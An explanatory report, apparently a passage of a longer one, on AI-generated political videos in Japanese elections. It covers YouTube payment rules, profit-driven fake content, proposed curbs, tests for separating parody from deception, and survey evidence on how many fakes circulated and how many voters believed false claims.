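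One-minute songs need far fewer views to qualify for advertising revenue as ordinary videos than as Shorts. Ordinary videos reach the required 4,000 hours after 240,000 complete viewings, while Shorts need about 40 times as many views. Even the AI grandmothers channel, with nearly six million views, did not yet qualify if all of them came from Shorts.

YouTube also reviews each channel before paying it, which typically takes about a month. Someone who opened a channel for the short February campaign would almost certainly have earned nothing from advertising before polling day. YouTube can still show advertisements on a channel's videos before approving it for payment, and keeps the creator's share.

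Creators in the programme receive 55% of the revenue from longer videos and 45% from Shorts, according to *YouTube Partner Program Requirements in 2026 (and How to Join)*, Carly's guide for the video software company Tella. Longer videos may also attract more views than people expect. Keio University researchers found that longer videos topped the view rankings in the 2024 lower house and Hyogo elections.

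The programme will become harder to join on 1 February 2027, when new channels will need 8,000 hours of viewing or 20 million views of Shorts. Channels already in the programme can stay, but will earn from Shorts only while they have had at least 10 million Shorts views in the previous 90 days. A channel whose Shorts do well only at election time could lose that income between elections.

YouTube pays for AI-made videos. In 2025 it said that channels using AI "remain eligible for monetization", according to AdTech Today's *YouTube Updates Monetization Policy to Address Inauthentic Content*. But it does not pay for mass-produced or repetitive material. It has renamed this rule twice, to "inauthentic content" in July 2025 and "Generic or Repetitive Content" a year later, and said both times that the policy had not changed.

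The 2026 wording makes it clearer to creators what YouTube won't pay for. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) lists videos that put the same characters in the same situation with the same outcome, and AI content that looks made from a template. YouTube also won't pay for realistic pictures that trick viewers into believing something false, such as that a celebrity has died, or for AI characters that pose as human experts and give advice on politics.

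An AI grandmother who makes the same complaint in every video might break YouTube's rule on repetition, but viewers are unlikely to mistake her for an expert. The fake Kishida bulletin could count as a deceptive picture. A carefully made song about Trump and Putin seems safe, but 50 near-copies might not be, because YouTube judges the channel as a whole. A separate rule on reused content covers clips of real footage.

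### What a million views might earn

YouTube pays no fixed rate per view. The amount depends on how many advertisements run, who is watching and how many viewers subscribe to YouTube Premium. There is no reliable figure for Japanese political videos, so the best available calculation applies the published shares to assumed revenues. These are in the first column and were chosen to cover a wide range.

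| Assumed revenue per 1,000 views | Creator's income from 1 million views, longer video | Creator's income from 1 million views, Short |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $55 | $45 |
| $1 | $550 | $450 |
| $5 | $2,750 | $2,250 |

Shorts probably belong near the top of the table, where revenue is lowest, because a viewer may swipe through several between advertisements.

The footage for the one-minute song in the earlier example cost between $19.20 and $153.60, depending on the model. If a longer-format video earned $1 per 1,000 views and the creator kept 55% of that, it would cover the higher cost after about 279,000 views. A million views would leave the creator nearly $400 for about five hours' work.

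But few videos get a million views. A video with the February average of about 31,000 views would earn about $17 at the same rate, less than the cheapest footage in the example costs. A creator who uses free tools could still make a small profit if the channel qualifies for payment.

These sums apply only to YouTube. The video of Noda and Saito dancing spread on X, and it is not known whether its maker earned anything.

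### Political videos made for money

Some people make political videos for income, including some of the people who made clips of the July 2025 campaign. The former company employee described by The Japan Times had started making videos months before Ishimaru's run for governor of Tokyo made the power of clips obvious.

In May 2026 the Asahi described a more organised business. It reported that video sites were full of AI-made stories praising Japan and disparaging Chinese people, often not labelled as fact or fiction. In one, Chinese visitors who damaged cherry trees developed strange symptoms. Some of the videos had hundreds of thousands of views and earned advertising revenue, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers... AI-Driven Anti-Chinese Content Spreads in Japan*.

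The Asahi interviewed a man in his twenties who had edited such videos as a subcontractor. "I had no particular ideology or grudge against foreigners," he said. He had answered a recruitment-site advertisement for someone to edit videos of "overseas reactions criticizing China", which he saw as a simple job to do at home. Someone else supplied the scripts, and he used AI to make pictures of the characters and scenes.

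He also worked from a manual that told editors to use real place names even when the story was invented, and to make the sound easy to follow because most viewers were elderly. He felt uneasy at first but assumed viewers would realise the stories were fiction. About six months later he wondered who was watching, searched for the titles, and found that his videos were being posted one after another.

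His account shows that someone can help make hostile political content without believing any of it. But he spoke only for himself, and the people who ran the channels may have had stronger views or simply wanted the money.

Neither group reveals much about people who make AI parodies of politicians, because the clip-makers cut up real footage and the anti-China videos told stories about invented people. Such stories are also easier to produce by formula than satire is. An editor can make the tenth cherry-tree story from the same manual as the first, while a joke about a politician usually needs a new idea and good timing. Channels like the AI grandmothers one, which rely on a stock character and a steady supply of grievances, come closest to the business the Asahi described.

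Creators may also earn money from political clients. According to FCCJ, Japanese media reported that the Takaichi camp spent about 84 million yen on promotion in the 2024 LDP leadership race, including about 34 million yen, or roughly 40%, on video production and social media. Matsui says he made his videos during the race a year later, and the 2024 spending is not evidence that anyone paid him.

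### Influence and fun

*Weekly Bunshun*'s account of Matsui's operation describes a serious attempt at political influence. FCCJ repeats the magazine's claim that he collected 20 smartphones, created three Gmail accounts for each, and used them to open accounts on X, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. With one account per service for each address, that would make up to 240 accounts. If the disputed story is true, that much effort suggests he was not doing it just as a joke.

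People outside the campaigns can reach more viewers than the candidates do. In the 2026 election for governor of Okinawa, videos about the race had 183 million views on YouTube, of which the official accounts of the two main candidates, Denny Tamaki and Genta Koja, received about 1.5%. Not all the remaining views went to private creators, since news organisations also post on YouTube. Local newspapers examined the 100 most-viewed videos and found that 60 were negative about Tamaki, none were positive about him, and none were negative about Koja, the journalist Daisuke Furuta (2026) reported in *SNS規制は効くのか*.

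It is much harder to establish whether such videos change votes. In a February 2026 exit poll, the Centrist Reform Alliance won 8.9% of voters who had relied on social media and video sites and 20.8% of those who had not, according to Adnkronos' *43 Pct Used Social Media, Video Sites for Voting Decisions*. The many negative videos about the party may have contributed to this gap, but the Constitutional Democrats, who later joined the Alliance, already had a similar one in July 2025. The voters' ages may explain much of the gap in both elections.

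The LDP's position changed far more. In 2025 it did much worse among online voters than among other voters, but in February 2026 it won 37.9% of online voters and 38.8% of the rest. Takaichi's popularity could explain both the votes and the flattering videos.

Many creators probably earn little or nothing and post because they enjoy it or have something to say. The payment thresholds and the low average view count support this, though some will have tried to make money and failed. The Kishida video's maker is the best example of someone posting for fun, though his remark about prime ministers getting attention suggests he also wanted an audience. Aoyama may find making a song about peace rewarding in itself, but there is no reliable information on whether he earns money from his channel.

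### Proposals to stop the payments

The internal affairs ministry wants platforms to reduce the financial incentive. Its draft guideline, published on 23 October 2026, recommends that they stop paying people who post information likely to harm the fairness of an election. It also suggests stricter checks before payment, a notice identifying posters who receive payments, and changes to schemes that pay according to views (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026, *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案*). The ministry took public comments until 24 November and plans to bring the guideline into force on 1 March 2027, together with the election law that parliament passed in July.

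The law covers 13 large companies, including Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The ministry added the latest four in August, among them the operators of the art site pixiv and the blogging site note, according to INTERNET Watch's *総務省、「pixiv」「note」など情プラ法の「大規模プラットフォーム事業者」に追加、誹謗中傷への迅速な対応など求める* (2026).

Each company must act against harmful election information but can choose its own measures, so it does not have to stop any payments. The ministry cannot punish a company for choosing weak measures. The ministry can order a company to publish the required annual report on what it has done, and a company that defies the order faces a fine of up to 100 million yen.

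The draft gives no concrete examples of harmful posts, because the ministry feared that examples would lead platforms to delete too much. Platforms would have to decide for themselves whether a video of two party leaders dancing distorts the facts or is an obvious joke.

A Change.org petition with 35,605 verified signatures goes further and calls for platforms to suspend payments for all political videos during elections. Platforms would then not have to judge which videos are false, but people who post accurate clips or honest commentary would also lose income. Neither proposal would affect people who post for fun or people whom campaigns pay directly.

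Furuta expects that stopping payments would reduce posts made for money, but doubts that anyone outside the companies could tell by how much. A platform can count the channels it has stopped paying, but measuring the effect on what voters saw would require data that independent researchers in Japan often can't get. TikTok, for example, offers its research tools in the United States, Europe and Brazil but not in Japan, and X charges for access to its data.

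## Where does parody end and deception begin?

The internal affairs ministry's draft guideline leaves platforms to decide which election videos distort the facts and which are obvious jokes. There are at least five ways to tell them apart: the maker's intention, what a reasonable viewer would believe, whether the scene is plausible, whether the video is labeled, and the harm it does. These tests give mostly the same result for footage of Trump and Putin singing, but conflicting results for the fake Kishida bulletin.

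### Parody, satire, hoax and deception

A parody is an imitation of a person or work that the maker intends people to recognise as an imitation, usually for humour or comment. European Union copyright law defines it more narrowly. In a 2014 case about a parody by a member of a Flemish nationalist party, the EU's highest court held that a parody must evoke an existing work, be noticeably different from it, and express humour or mockery, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The ruling doesn't apply in Japan, but the altered broadcast of Noda and Saito fits the definition well, since there was a real broadcast to make fun of. The Trump and Putin video seems to imitate two people rather than a particular work.

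In *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, Declercq (2018) argues that satire must aim both to entertain and to critique, which means opposing something on moral grounds and analysing what is wrong with it. Declercq contrasts John Oliver's television coverage of FIFA, football's world governing body, with that of the British panel show *Mock the Week*. Oliver argued at length that FIFA would take the profits of the 2014 World Cup and leave Brazil with the costs. The *Mock the Week* guests mostly made jokes about the FIFA president's name, and Declercq calls these jokes "pseudo-satire". Other scholars think satire is too varied to define so strictly. Under Declercq's definition, a video of two party leaders dancing is satire only if the dance makes some point about them.

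A hoax is a fabrication that its maker presents as real so that people will believe it. Some hoaxers reveal the trick later, but until then their audience is deceived.

Deception means causing, or trying to cause, an audience to believe something false. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by accident. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", would include a white object that looks red in a certain light. Many philosophers therefore say that deceiving must be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief whether or not it is intended. They also say that deceiving requires success, so a fake that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive.

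People can deceive without stating anything, for example by wearing a police uniform when they are not officers. A real broadcaster's logo on a fake bulletin can deceive in the same way. A video can also deceive people even if it is a joke. In the encyclopedia's example, a thief who is asked about some missing money replies sarcastically, "Yeah, right, of course I did." The words are true, but the tone leads the listener to think the thief is innocent.

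### What the maker intended

The same words can be honest or dishonest depending on the speaker's intent. An actor who confesses to murder on stage isn't lying. When Mark Antony tells the Roman crowd that Brutus is an honourable man, he expects them to understand the opposite. By this standard, creators who expect their audience to get the joke have done nothing dishonest, even if a few people miss it. People usually assign blame in the same way, judging accidents less harshly than deliberate acts.

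Viewers can't see what a maker intended. Many makers are anonymous, and those who face a public row have a reason to say they were joking. GMO Brand Security's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026), a study with the AI company NABLAS, covered about 3.5 million posts, images and videos from the February campaign. It concluded that current technology could not establish the intention behind such material quickly and accurately.

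Supporters of the intention test can reply that courts and ordinary people routinely infer intentions from evidence. The Kishida video first appeared on Niconico, which supports its maker's claim that it was a joke, but the broadcaster's logo and "Breaking News" ticker could be part of a spoof or a way to fool people.

Carelessness is harder to judge. The man who edited anti-China stories assumed viewers would recognise them as fiction, though his manual required real place names. He may not have wanted to deceive anyone, but the manual gave him reason to suspect that some viewers would believe the stories.

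### What a reasonable viewer would believe

Judging a video by how viewers understand it removes the need to guess the maker's motives. Under this test, makers aren't responsible if only the most gullible viewers are fooled, but they can't excuse a convincing fake by saying they made it for fun.

California took this approach in an election law covering media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which fought the law, quotes this wording from the court's decision. A federal judge struck the law down in August 2025, partly because almost anyone could have sued over a video.

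The EU's highest court also focused on the audience in an April 2026 case about pastiche, which openly borrows from an existing work to pay tribute to it, joke about it or criticise it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU*, it is enough that a person familiar with the original would recognise the new work as a pastiche, and nobody has to prove that the maker intended one.

The California law and the EU court used different hypothetical viewers as their standard, and that choice can decide whether a video counts as parody or deception. A Niconico regular would probably have recognized the Kishida video as a joke, while someone scrolling through X for news could reasonably have believed it.

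Research on satirical news suggests that such mistakes are common. *Too many people think satirical news is real*, from Ohio State News, describes a six-month survey of Americans by communication researchers. Every two weeks, the researchers picked ten of the most shared false political stories on social media, some satirical and some meant to mislead. They then asked a representative group of more than 800 people whether claims based on those stories were true, and how confident they were. The surveys covered 120 falsehoods in total.

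Two satirical sites, *The Babylon Bee* and *The Onion*, were the source of 32 of those falsehoods, more than a quarter.

| | The Babylon Bee | The Onion |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods in the surveys | 23 | 9 |
| Party whose supporters were more often fooled | Republicans | Democrats |
| Confident belief | At least 15% of Republicans called 8 of the 23 claims "definitely true" | Almost 1 in 8 Democrats was certain of one claim |

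One of the most widely believed *Babylon Bee* falsehoods came from quotations invented for the Democratic politician Ilhan Omar. The *Onion* claim was that Kellyanne Conway, a Trump adviser, had questioned the value of the rule of law. Both claims fitted what the women's opponents already thought of them. The researchers also noted that readers can spot an exaggeration only if they know the issue and how politicians normally talk.

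These figures are weaker evidence about satire itself than they appear, because in these surveys the researchers asked people about the claims without showing them the original articles. Some respondents may have heard a claim from a friend, or found it believable without having heard it before. The study also covered written stories in the United States, and a video of a dancing politician may be much easier to recognise as a joke than a dry headline.

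Still, the results reveal a weakness in the reasonable viewer test. A joke that 85% of people get would probably count as parody under the test, but if the video had a million views, 150,000 of them would be by people who took it at face value. Supporters can answer that a rule strict enough to protect every viewer would ban most satire. They can also adjust the test to consider the people a video reaches and how casually they usually watch.

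### Whether the scene is plausible

Some scenes are so absurd that asking about the maker or the audience seems unnecessary. *The Babylon Bee* once reported that Trump had put Joe Biden in charge of airport security because of Biden's experience touching people inappropriately. Trump and Putin singing together about peace seems about as unlikely.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen argues that a lie must be believable to someone who has only the statement to go on, even if everyone present knows it is false. By the same test, if nobody who saw only the clip could believe it, its creator would not really be claiming anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers find Sorensen's account of what counts as a claim unclear. The test still works well enough for absurd clips.

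Plausibility depends on what viewers know, however, and politics is strange enough to make it an unreliable test. In October 2025 Trump posted an AI video of himself in a crown, flying a fighter jet and dropping what looked like excrement on protesters. Someone who had only heard about the video might have assumed that a satirist had invented the story.

An absurd scene can still make a believable claim. If a cartoon penguin announces the wrong polling day, some viewers may believe the date and miss the vote, even though they know the penguin isn't real. A test based on plausibility can account for this by covering the message as well as the picture. But plausible content isn't necessarily deceptive, since most television drama is realistic and few viewers mistake it for news.

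### Whether the video has a label

Labels appeal to lawmakers because anyone can check for them. An honest creator can add one in seconds and avoid an argument about intentions. Japan's July 2026 election law takes this approach, as The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026) reported.

Comedians object that a label spoils the joke. Christopher Kohls, who makes AI parodies of politicians, and *The Babylon Bee* challenged California's law on election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The law allowed satire that carried a notice, but the notice had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen. Judge John Mendez wrote, "A mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," as quoted in Legal Insurrection's *California's "Deepfake" Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional,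 Federal Court Rules* (2025). He accepted that political deepfakes can threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in dealing with them, but found that the state could have done so with fewer restrictions on speech.

That argument is strong against a notice that fills the screen, but much weaker against a small one in the corner. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, who agreed with an earlier ruling by Mendez in the case, told the reporter Ashley Belanger that narrower rules might be possible, such as rules against deepfakes that mislead people about how to vote.

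An AI label also shows only how someone made a video. It would not have applied to the false video about Ishiba threatening a newscaster, which used ordinary editing. Many people use AI for honest purposes, and GMO Brand Security warns against treating AI use as proof of disinformation. A "satire" label would be more informative. The Ohio State researchers found that such labels made people less likely to believe or share a story, but a dishonest creator could put one on a hoax.

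### Whether it does harm

It makes sense to judge fake videos by the damage they might do, since that is why people worry about them. A false video that hurts nobody hardly needs a rule, but a fake confession during a campaign could make a candidate lose the election, even if its maker meant no harm.

Harm is a poor test for telling parody from deception, because satire is supposed to hurt its target. A joke that makes a prime minister look foolish may damage their reputation more than a clumsy hoax does, and an accurate report of corruption may damage it more than either. If harm were the test, the most effective satire would be removed first.

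A better version of the harm test counts only harm caused by false beliefs. The Kishida video would meet it if voters rejected him because they thought he really made those sexual remarks, but not if they laughed and thought less of him. Applying the test requires knowing what viewers believed, so it can't identify deception on its own. It is more useful for judging how serious a deception is. It also leaves out some real injuries, because a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

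### How the same video can change category

Shortening a parody video can make it deceptive, even if no one alters what the people in it say or do. The version of the Kishida video that spread on X kept only about 13% of the original. The cut removed any signs of parody in the rest of the video but left the logo and the ticker.

Losing the caption can have a similar effect. A creator may write "AI parody" in the title or description, but someone who downloads the video and posts it elsewhere can leave those words out. GMO Brand Security notes that the source and context easily disappear when people reshare material, and platforms often strip out the metadata that might have helped someone trace the file.

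Short-video feeds make this worse even when nobody reposts anything. If a one-minute song opens with two leaders at a lectern and the singing starts later, someone who watches only the first three seconds may remember a summit. Viewers could see the Kishida video's news graphics at a glance but had to listen for a while to realise how unlikely the words were.

Whether a video deceives viewers also depends on what they know about the people in it. Japanese voters who follow politics would find it very odd for Noda and Saito to dance in a formal campaign broadcast. A foreign viewer who has never heard of either man might take it for a real advertisement. Many Japanese viewers would be in the same position with a video about a Philippine senator.

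A video can also seem to mean something different when someone else posts it. In early 2025, Trump shared an AI video that imagined Gaza as a luxury resort. *How Trump's Use of AI Videos Is Changing His Political Playbook* (Schneid and Chow, 2025) reports that independent producers had made it to parody Trump's rhetoric, but many people took his post as support for his own proposal to redevelop the territory.

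In such cases the original maker may be innocent while the reposter is not. Under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, people deceive when they intentionally cause a false belief that they don't themselves hold, even if they don't know it is false. That would include someone who reposts a clip as news without caring whether it is real, as long as they want others to believe it.

Creators can make a parody easier to recognize by showing within the video itself that it is a joke. Viewers can spot a ridiculous costume or a visible watermark in every frame even if the caption is lost or they watch for only three seconds, though someone determined to deceive can crop out a watermark in the corner.

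### Four videos under the five tests

The entries below are judgements based on published descriptions of the videos.

| Test | Trump and Putin singing | Noda and Saito dancing | Fake Kishida bulletin | Fake street interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention | Probably not to deceive | Unknown | A joke, according to the maker | Probably to deceive, but the maker is unknown |
| Reasonable viewer | Would see that it is fake | Would probably see that it is fake | Depends on the site and version | Could easily believe it |
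| Plausible scene | No | Dancing is possible, but very odd in a campaign broadcast | Realistic format, unlikely words | Yes |
| Label | Unknown | None reported | None reported, and the news graphics suggest it is real | None reported |
| Harm through false belief | Little | Probably little | Possible damage to Kishida and Nippon Television | Voters may overestimate a candidate's support |

The label test is the easiest to apply in principle, but it can't be applied here because the reports don't establish whether any of the videos had a label. The other tests give fairly consistent results for the first and last videos. A video of Trump and Putin singing is very unlikely to deceive anyone about a real event, whatever Aoyama intended.

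The tests give the most conflicting results for the Kishida video. It is a parody if judged by its maker's account of it, but it could deceive someone who saw the short version on X. It is also unclear whether the video meets the EU definition of parody. It mocked Kishida, but it may have copied the look of a news programme too closely to be noticeably different, as the definition requires.

The video of Noda and Saito dancing is closer to parody. It would be closer to deception if it included the red, communist-style logo, because a viewer could recognise the dance as fake and still think the party used that logo.

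A platform can probably judge a video best by asking what false factual claim an ordinary viewer would take from the version they see. It can then consider intention when deciding whom to blame, and harm when deciding how urgently to act. A label matters because it can change what viewers believe, but a platform can't decide on the label alone. By this test, the Kishida video was a parody on Niconico and potentially deceptive on X, and whoever posted the short version is partly responsible.

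### Invented supporters

Like the AI grandmothers, the people in the fake street interviews were invented, so viewers had no real voice or mannerisms to compare them with. A rule that covers only deepfakes of real people would not apply to these interviews.

The interviewees' words may not have been false, since "I support this candidate" is an opinion that plenty of real voters hold. But the footage falsely implies that these people exist and gave interviews. As with the police uniform, viewers draw that conclusion from what they see, because they know that street interviews normally show real passers-by.

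A street interview is persuasive because the speakers seem to have no connection to the candidate. This makes these videos harder to defend as dramatisations than advertisements in which actors play satisfied customers. Many viewers understand that advertisers use actors, an advertisement usually looks like one, and the product's maker has an obvious reason to praise it. If the creators of these videos wanted people to see the speakers as actors, they could have said so on screen.

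People have also faked larger shows of support. Full Fact's *Video shared with claims it shows a large ‘pro-Palestine’ demo in Japan* found that a video on X and Facebook, said to show thousands of people demonstrating for Palestine in Japan, was AI-generated. In AAP FactCheck's *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*, an expert said people might make fake crowd videos to mobilise support for a cause or simply to get views, and warned that such fakes can also make people doubt real footage.

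In November 2026, four candidates in a city council by-election in Amagasaki, in western Japan, used posters with AI-generated faces that did not look like them, according to News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan*. The posters were less deceptive than the street interviews in one way, because the candidates existed. But voters have good reason to expect an election poster to show what the candidate looks like, and there was no obvious joke.

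### The right to ridicule

Creators and the people they depict tend to disagree about where parody becomes deception. The man who made the Kishida video defended it as a joke. Kohls and *The Babylon Bee* argued in court for the right to publish political parody without a notice. Most Japanese creators, including Aoyama, are not known to have said publicly where they would draw the line.

Politicians who complain usually object that they never said the words. The upper house member who protested in July 2025 complained about an imitated voice, and Azumi accused creators of misleading people for money. The Star reported no reaction from Noda or Saito to the dancing video. Nippon Television's complaint about its logo in the Kishida video is stronger than a politician's complaint about ridicule, because a news organisation depends on people trusting that bulletins carrying its name are real.

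Politicians also defend videos by calling them satire. When critics attacked Trump's fighter jet video, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the president was "using satire to make a point". The usual argument for protecting satire is that people without power need a way to criticise those who have it. Powerful people can answer back, and a government that could punish jokes about itself would soon call many of them deceptive. This argument gives little support to a president who mocks protesters, though he may still have the same legal right to free speech.

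Declercq draws a related distinction between defending criticism of the powerful and defending tolerance of ridicule in general. The example is a crude poem about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, by the German comedian Jan Böhmermann. One defender praised the poem as a moral act against an undemocratic ruler, while another thought it was in poor taste but said a free society had to allow it. Declercq warns that people also use the word "satire" as cover for malicious jokes.

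The case for tolerance still applies to a video of two party leaders dancing, even if it contains no criticism worth defending. Neither argument offers much support for the fake street interviews, because they ridiculed nobody and misled viewers about other voters.

Japanese fact-checkers have mostly focused on whether claims are true and where they come from, whether or not a video used AI. A Yomiuri editorial carried by QOSHE before the February election likewise urged voters to consult reliable sources rather than blindly accept what they found online. According to AI CERTs, the scholar Harumichi Yuasa pointed out that election law at the time did not address altered online broadcasts. Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan has focused on how readily people believe false news, which The Decoder describes as a threat to democracy.

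Even an obvious joke can leave a false impression. Viewers may know that an AI made the two leaders dance but still come away with a vague idea that the men are unserious, or remember a line months later and forget that it came from a parody. Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit on television as a joke, yet researchers found that conservatives regularly took the performance as a sincere expression of his views, even though they knew they were watching a comedy programme.

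This is a good reason for creators to be careful with invented quotations and realistic news graphics, but a poor reason to ban ridicule. Comedians have always tried to make audiences think politicians are silly, which is an opinion, whereas believing an invented confession is a factual mistake that a fact-checker can correct.

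## Are viewers deceived, and was there a flood of fakes?

Warnings about AI videos in Japanese elections often mix three questions: how many fakes there were, how many viewers believed them and whether they changed votes. There is some useful evidence on the number of fakes. The evidence on belief is mostly about other kinds of falsehood, and there is very little evidence on whether the videos changed votes.

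### How much AI content was there?

During the February 2026 campaign, The Decoder wrote that Japanese voters were struggling with a "flood" of AI-generated fakes. Business & Human Rights Centre described an online space "increasingly being overwhelmed" by misleading and fabricated content. Both repeated reporting by The Japan Times, so they are largely the same account. The Decoder gave striking examples to support the word "flood" but no overall count.

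GMO Brand Security and the AI company NABLAS searched X, TikTok and Facebook for 1,391 election keywords, such as the names of parties and candidates. The search returned 3,518,661 items from 27 January, the first official day of campaigning, to 7 February, the day before the vote. The companies detected no marked rise in AI fakes.

The companies first used software to look for visible watermarks, which show what tool or publisher produced a picture. They also looked for metadata, which can record when and on what device someone made a file, but many files had lost theirs because platforms re-encode uploads. Finally, NABLAS used AI to look for signs of generation, such as visual inconsistencies. These signs could suggest AI use, but a person often still had to read the post and its comments to judge whether it was misleading, and by then it might have spread widely.

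The companies considered visible watermarks the most accurate of these methods for spotting AI content. But the watermarks they found also belonged to news organisations, production companies, platforms and private individuals, so a real television clip with a channel logo would count as watermarked. The method would also miss an AI video if its maker had cropped out the mark or used a tool that adds none. It is therefore hard to say how much AI material the 3.5 million items contained.

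The study also reports that the share of AI-generated videos and images rose to as much as 1.46 times its earlier level. This conflicts with the main finding less than it seems to, because the analysts searched each platform for the largest relative rise between any two days from 28 January to 7 February, and 1.46 was the highest result. The figure also appears to be based on the share of items with any visible watermark, which could have risen because people reposted more television clips as the vote approached. Nor does the ratio show how large the share was, since it could have risen from 1% to 1.46% or from 20% to 29.2%.

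The finding of no marked rise has a similar weakness, because the companies started collecting on 27 January, the first day of the campaign, and had no earlier data for comparison. The study is therefore decent evidence that AI fakes did not surge during those 12 days, but it cannot rule out that they were already common at the start and stayed common throughout.

The total includes reposts, so a single popular video could be counted thousands of times. The data is therefore a better guide to what circulated than to how many fakes people made. The companies also found that posts with AI-generated videos or images tended to spread more easily on X and Facebook, so a few fakes could reach many people.

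The study's biggest gap is YouTube, which the companies left out although election videos there drew about 2.8 billion views. The AI grandmothers channel was on YouTube, so the study could have found its videos only if someone had reposted them elsewhere. Even if all of the channel's nearly six million views came from the campaign, they would be only about 0.2% of the YouTube total.

One of the two companies, GMO Brand Security, also has a commercial interest in the subject. It lists its business as brand security, internet domains and intellectual property protection in its English summary, *Social Media Research Report on the February 2026 General Election* (2026). A company that protects clients from impersonation would probably gain more from an alarming result, so its finding of no marked rise is slightly more believable. Its commercial interest is more of a reason to be cautious about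 its recommendations, which include wider use of official account badges, than about this finding.

Fact-checkers saw a clear increase in suspected AI fakes between the two elections. Daisuke Furuta, who edits the Japan Fact-Check Centre, counted 96 fact-checks that the centre, newspapers and broadcasters published during the February campaign. Sixteen dealt with material that the checkers suspected was AI-made, compared with one in the July 2025 election. Some of the fakes flattered their subjects, including deepfakes that supported Prime Minister Takaichi.

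These 16 articles don't show that AI produced a sixth of the false material online, because fact-checkers choose what to check, several outlets may check the same video, and a strange new AI clip is a more attractive subject than another misleading caption. But the rise from one to 16 in under seven months is too large to attribute merely to a change in what fact-checkers find interesting.

OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026) also reports that around 400 China-linked accounts used generative AI to spread disinformation about Takaichi, including images. According to the entry's machine-written assessment, the campaign harmed people by manipulating public opinion. The number of accounts can't establish that, since 400 accounts may post a great deal that hardly anyone sees.

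AI fakes were probably much more common in February 2026 than in July 2025, and a few were very popular, but there is no good evidence that they made up a large share of what voters saw. Calling this a "flood" may be fair if it means that people kept coming across AI fakes, but it is misleading if it suggests that the fakes crowded out everything else.

### Where the 51.5% figure comes from

The most widely quoted number on belief is 51.5%, which The Decoder attributed to the researcher Shinichi Yamaguchi and described as the share of respondents who believed fake news to be true. Readers of an article about AI fakes could easily take this to mean that half of Japanese people are deceived by them.

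The original survey measured something much narrower. Yamaguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (山口, 渡辺, 2024) published it in *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究*, a report from a research project with Google Japan. They ran it online from 1 to 5 February 2024, using a market research company's panel of people aged 15 to 69. They first asked 20,000 people whether they had come across any of 15 false claims. For the main survey, they selected 3,700 who had come across at least one and 1,300 who had not, then weighted the results because the first group was overrepresented.

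All 15 claims had circulated in Japan in 2022 and 2023. Six were about domestic politics, and three each were about health, war and diversity. One was that the Kishida government would tax scholarships and unemployment benefits. Another was that saunas killed 17,000 people a year. The researchers listed all 15 as written statements and described none of them as an AI video. They discussed the fake Kishida bulletin elsewhere in the report as an example of generative AI misuse, but did not include it among the 15.

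People who had come across a claim could call it correct or false, or say they didn't know. On average across all 15 claims, with more weight given to claims that more people had seen, 51.5% of answers were "correct" and 14.5% were "false", which leaves 34.0% for "don't know".

The 51.5% is therefore a share of encounters with false claims, and someone who had come across five of the claims counts five times. Only 37.0% of people had come across any of them, so at most that many could have come across one and believed it. Even the best-known claim, that people could now change their legal gender without surgery, had reached only 15.2%.

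The method may also overstate belief. People probably forget claims that struck them as nonsense, and may think they have heard a claim before because it sounds right. But fact-checkers had already dealt with all 15 claims, so some people may have stopped believing them before the survey.

Age made little difference to the result. People's confidence in their own critical thinking seems to matter more. In slides for an internal affairs ministry panel in November 2024, Yamaguchi reported that people who rated their own critical thinking highly were more likely to believe false claims and pass them on, while people who actually had strong critical thinking or media literacy skills were less likely to spread them.

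The ministry found a similar figure in a newer survey of 2,820 people aged 15 and over, conducted between 31 March and 2 April 2025. *偽・誤情報を信じた人 47.7％に 総務省調査結果* (2025) reports that, among those who had come across false claims, an average of 47.7% thought they were correct or probably correct, and 26.7% thought they were false or probably false. This doesn't show that people had become harder to fool, because the ministry, unlike Yamaguchi's team, let respondents answer "probably".

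### What voters believed in February 2026

The figures from the February election are higher. Morihiro Ogasawara, a professor at Toyo University, surveyed voters aged 18 to 79 online from the night of the election until 10 February and received 1,793 valid responses. Jiji Press reported in *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* that about 80% of voters who came across false information believed it. The June 2026 issue of *Voters*, a magazine from an association that promotes fair elections, gives the results for each of the five claims.

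| False claim | Had seen or heard it (% of all respondents) | Believed it (% of those who had) |
|---|---|---|
| Condominium prices are rising because foreigners buy them as investments | 44.0 | 89.6 |
| Abolishing the Children and Families Agency would pay for tax cuts | 15.6 | 72.8 |
| A video of the crowd at a Centrist Reform Alliance street speech was AI-generated | 11.8 | 67.0 |
| Saito, the Alliance's co-leader, said some things matter more than human beings | 10.7 | 72.9 |
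| A photo of the crowd at a Takaichi speech really showed New Year's Eve in Shibuya | 5.9 | 65.1 |

Jiji reported that only about a quarter of respondents had encountered the condominium claim. The magazine's figure of 44.0% is more likely to be right, because the five percentages together then correspond to roughly the 1,585 total encounters that Ogasawara recorded.

The belief rate also depends on the denominator. Respondents believed the claim in 79.9% of encounters, while 45.9% of all respondents believed at least one of the five claims. Both figures depend heavily on the condominium claim, which accounts for about half of the encounters. Without it, the per-encounter rate falls to about 70%. Many people may also have blamed foreign buyers for high prices long before this campaign.

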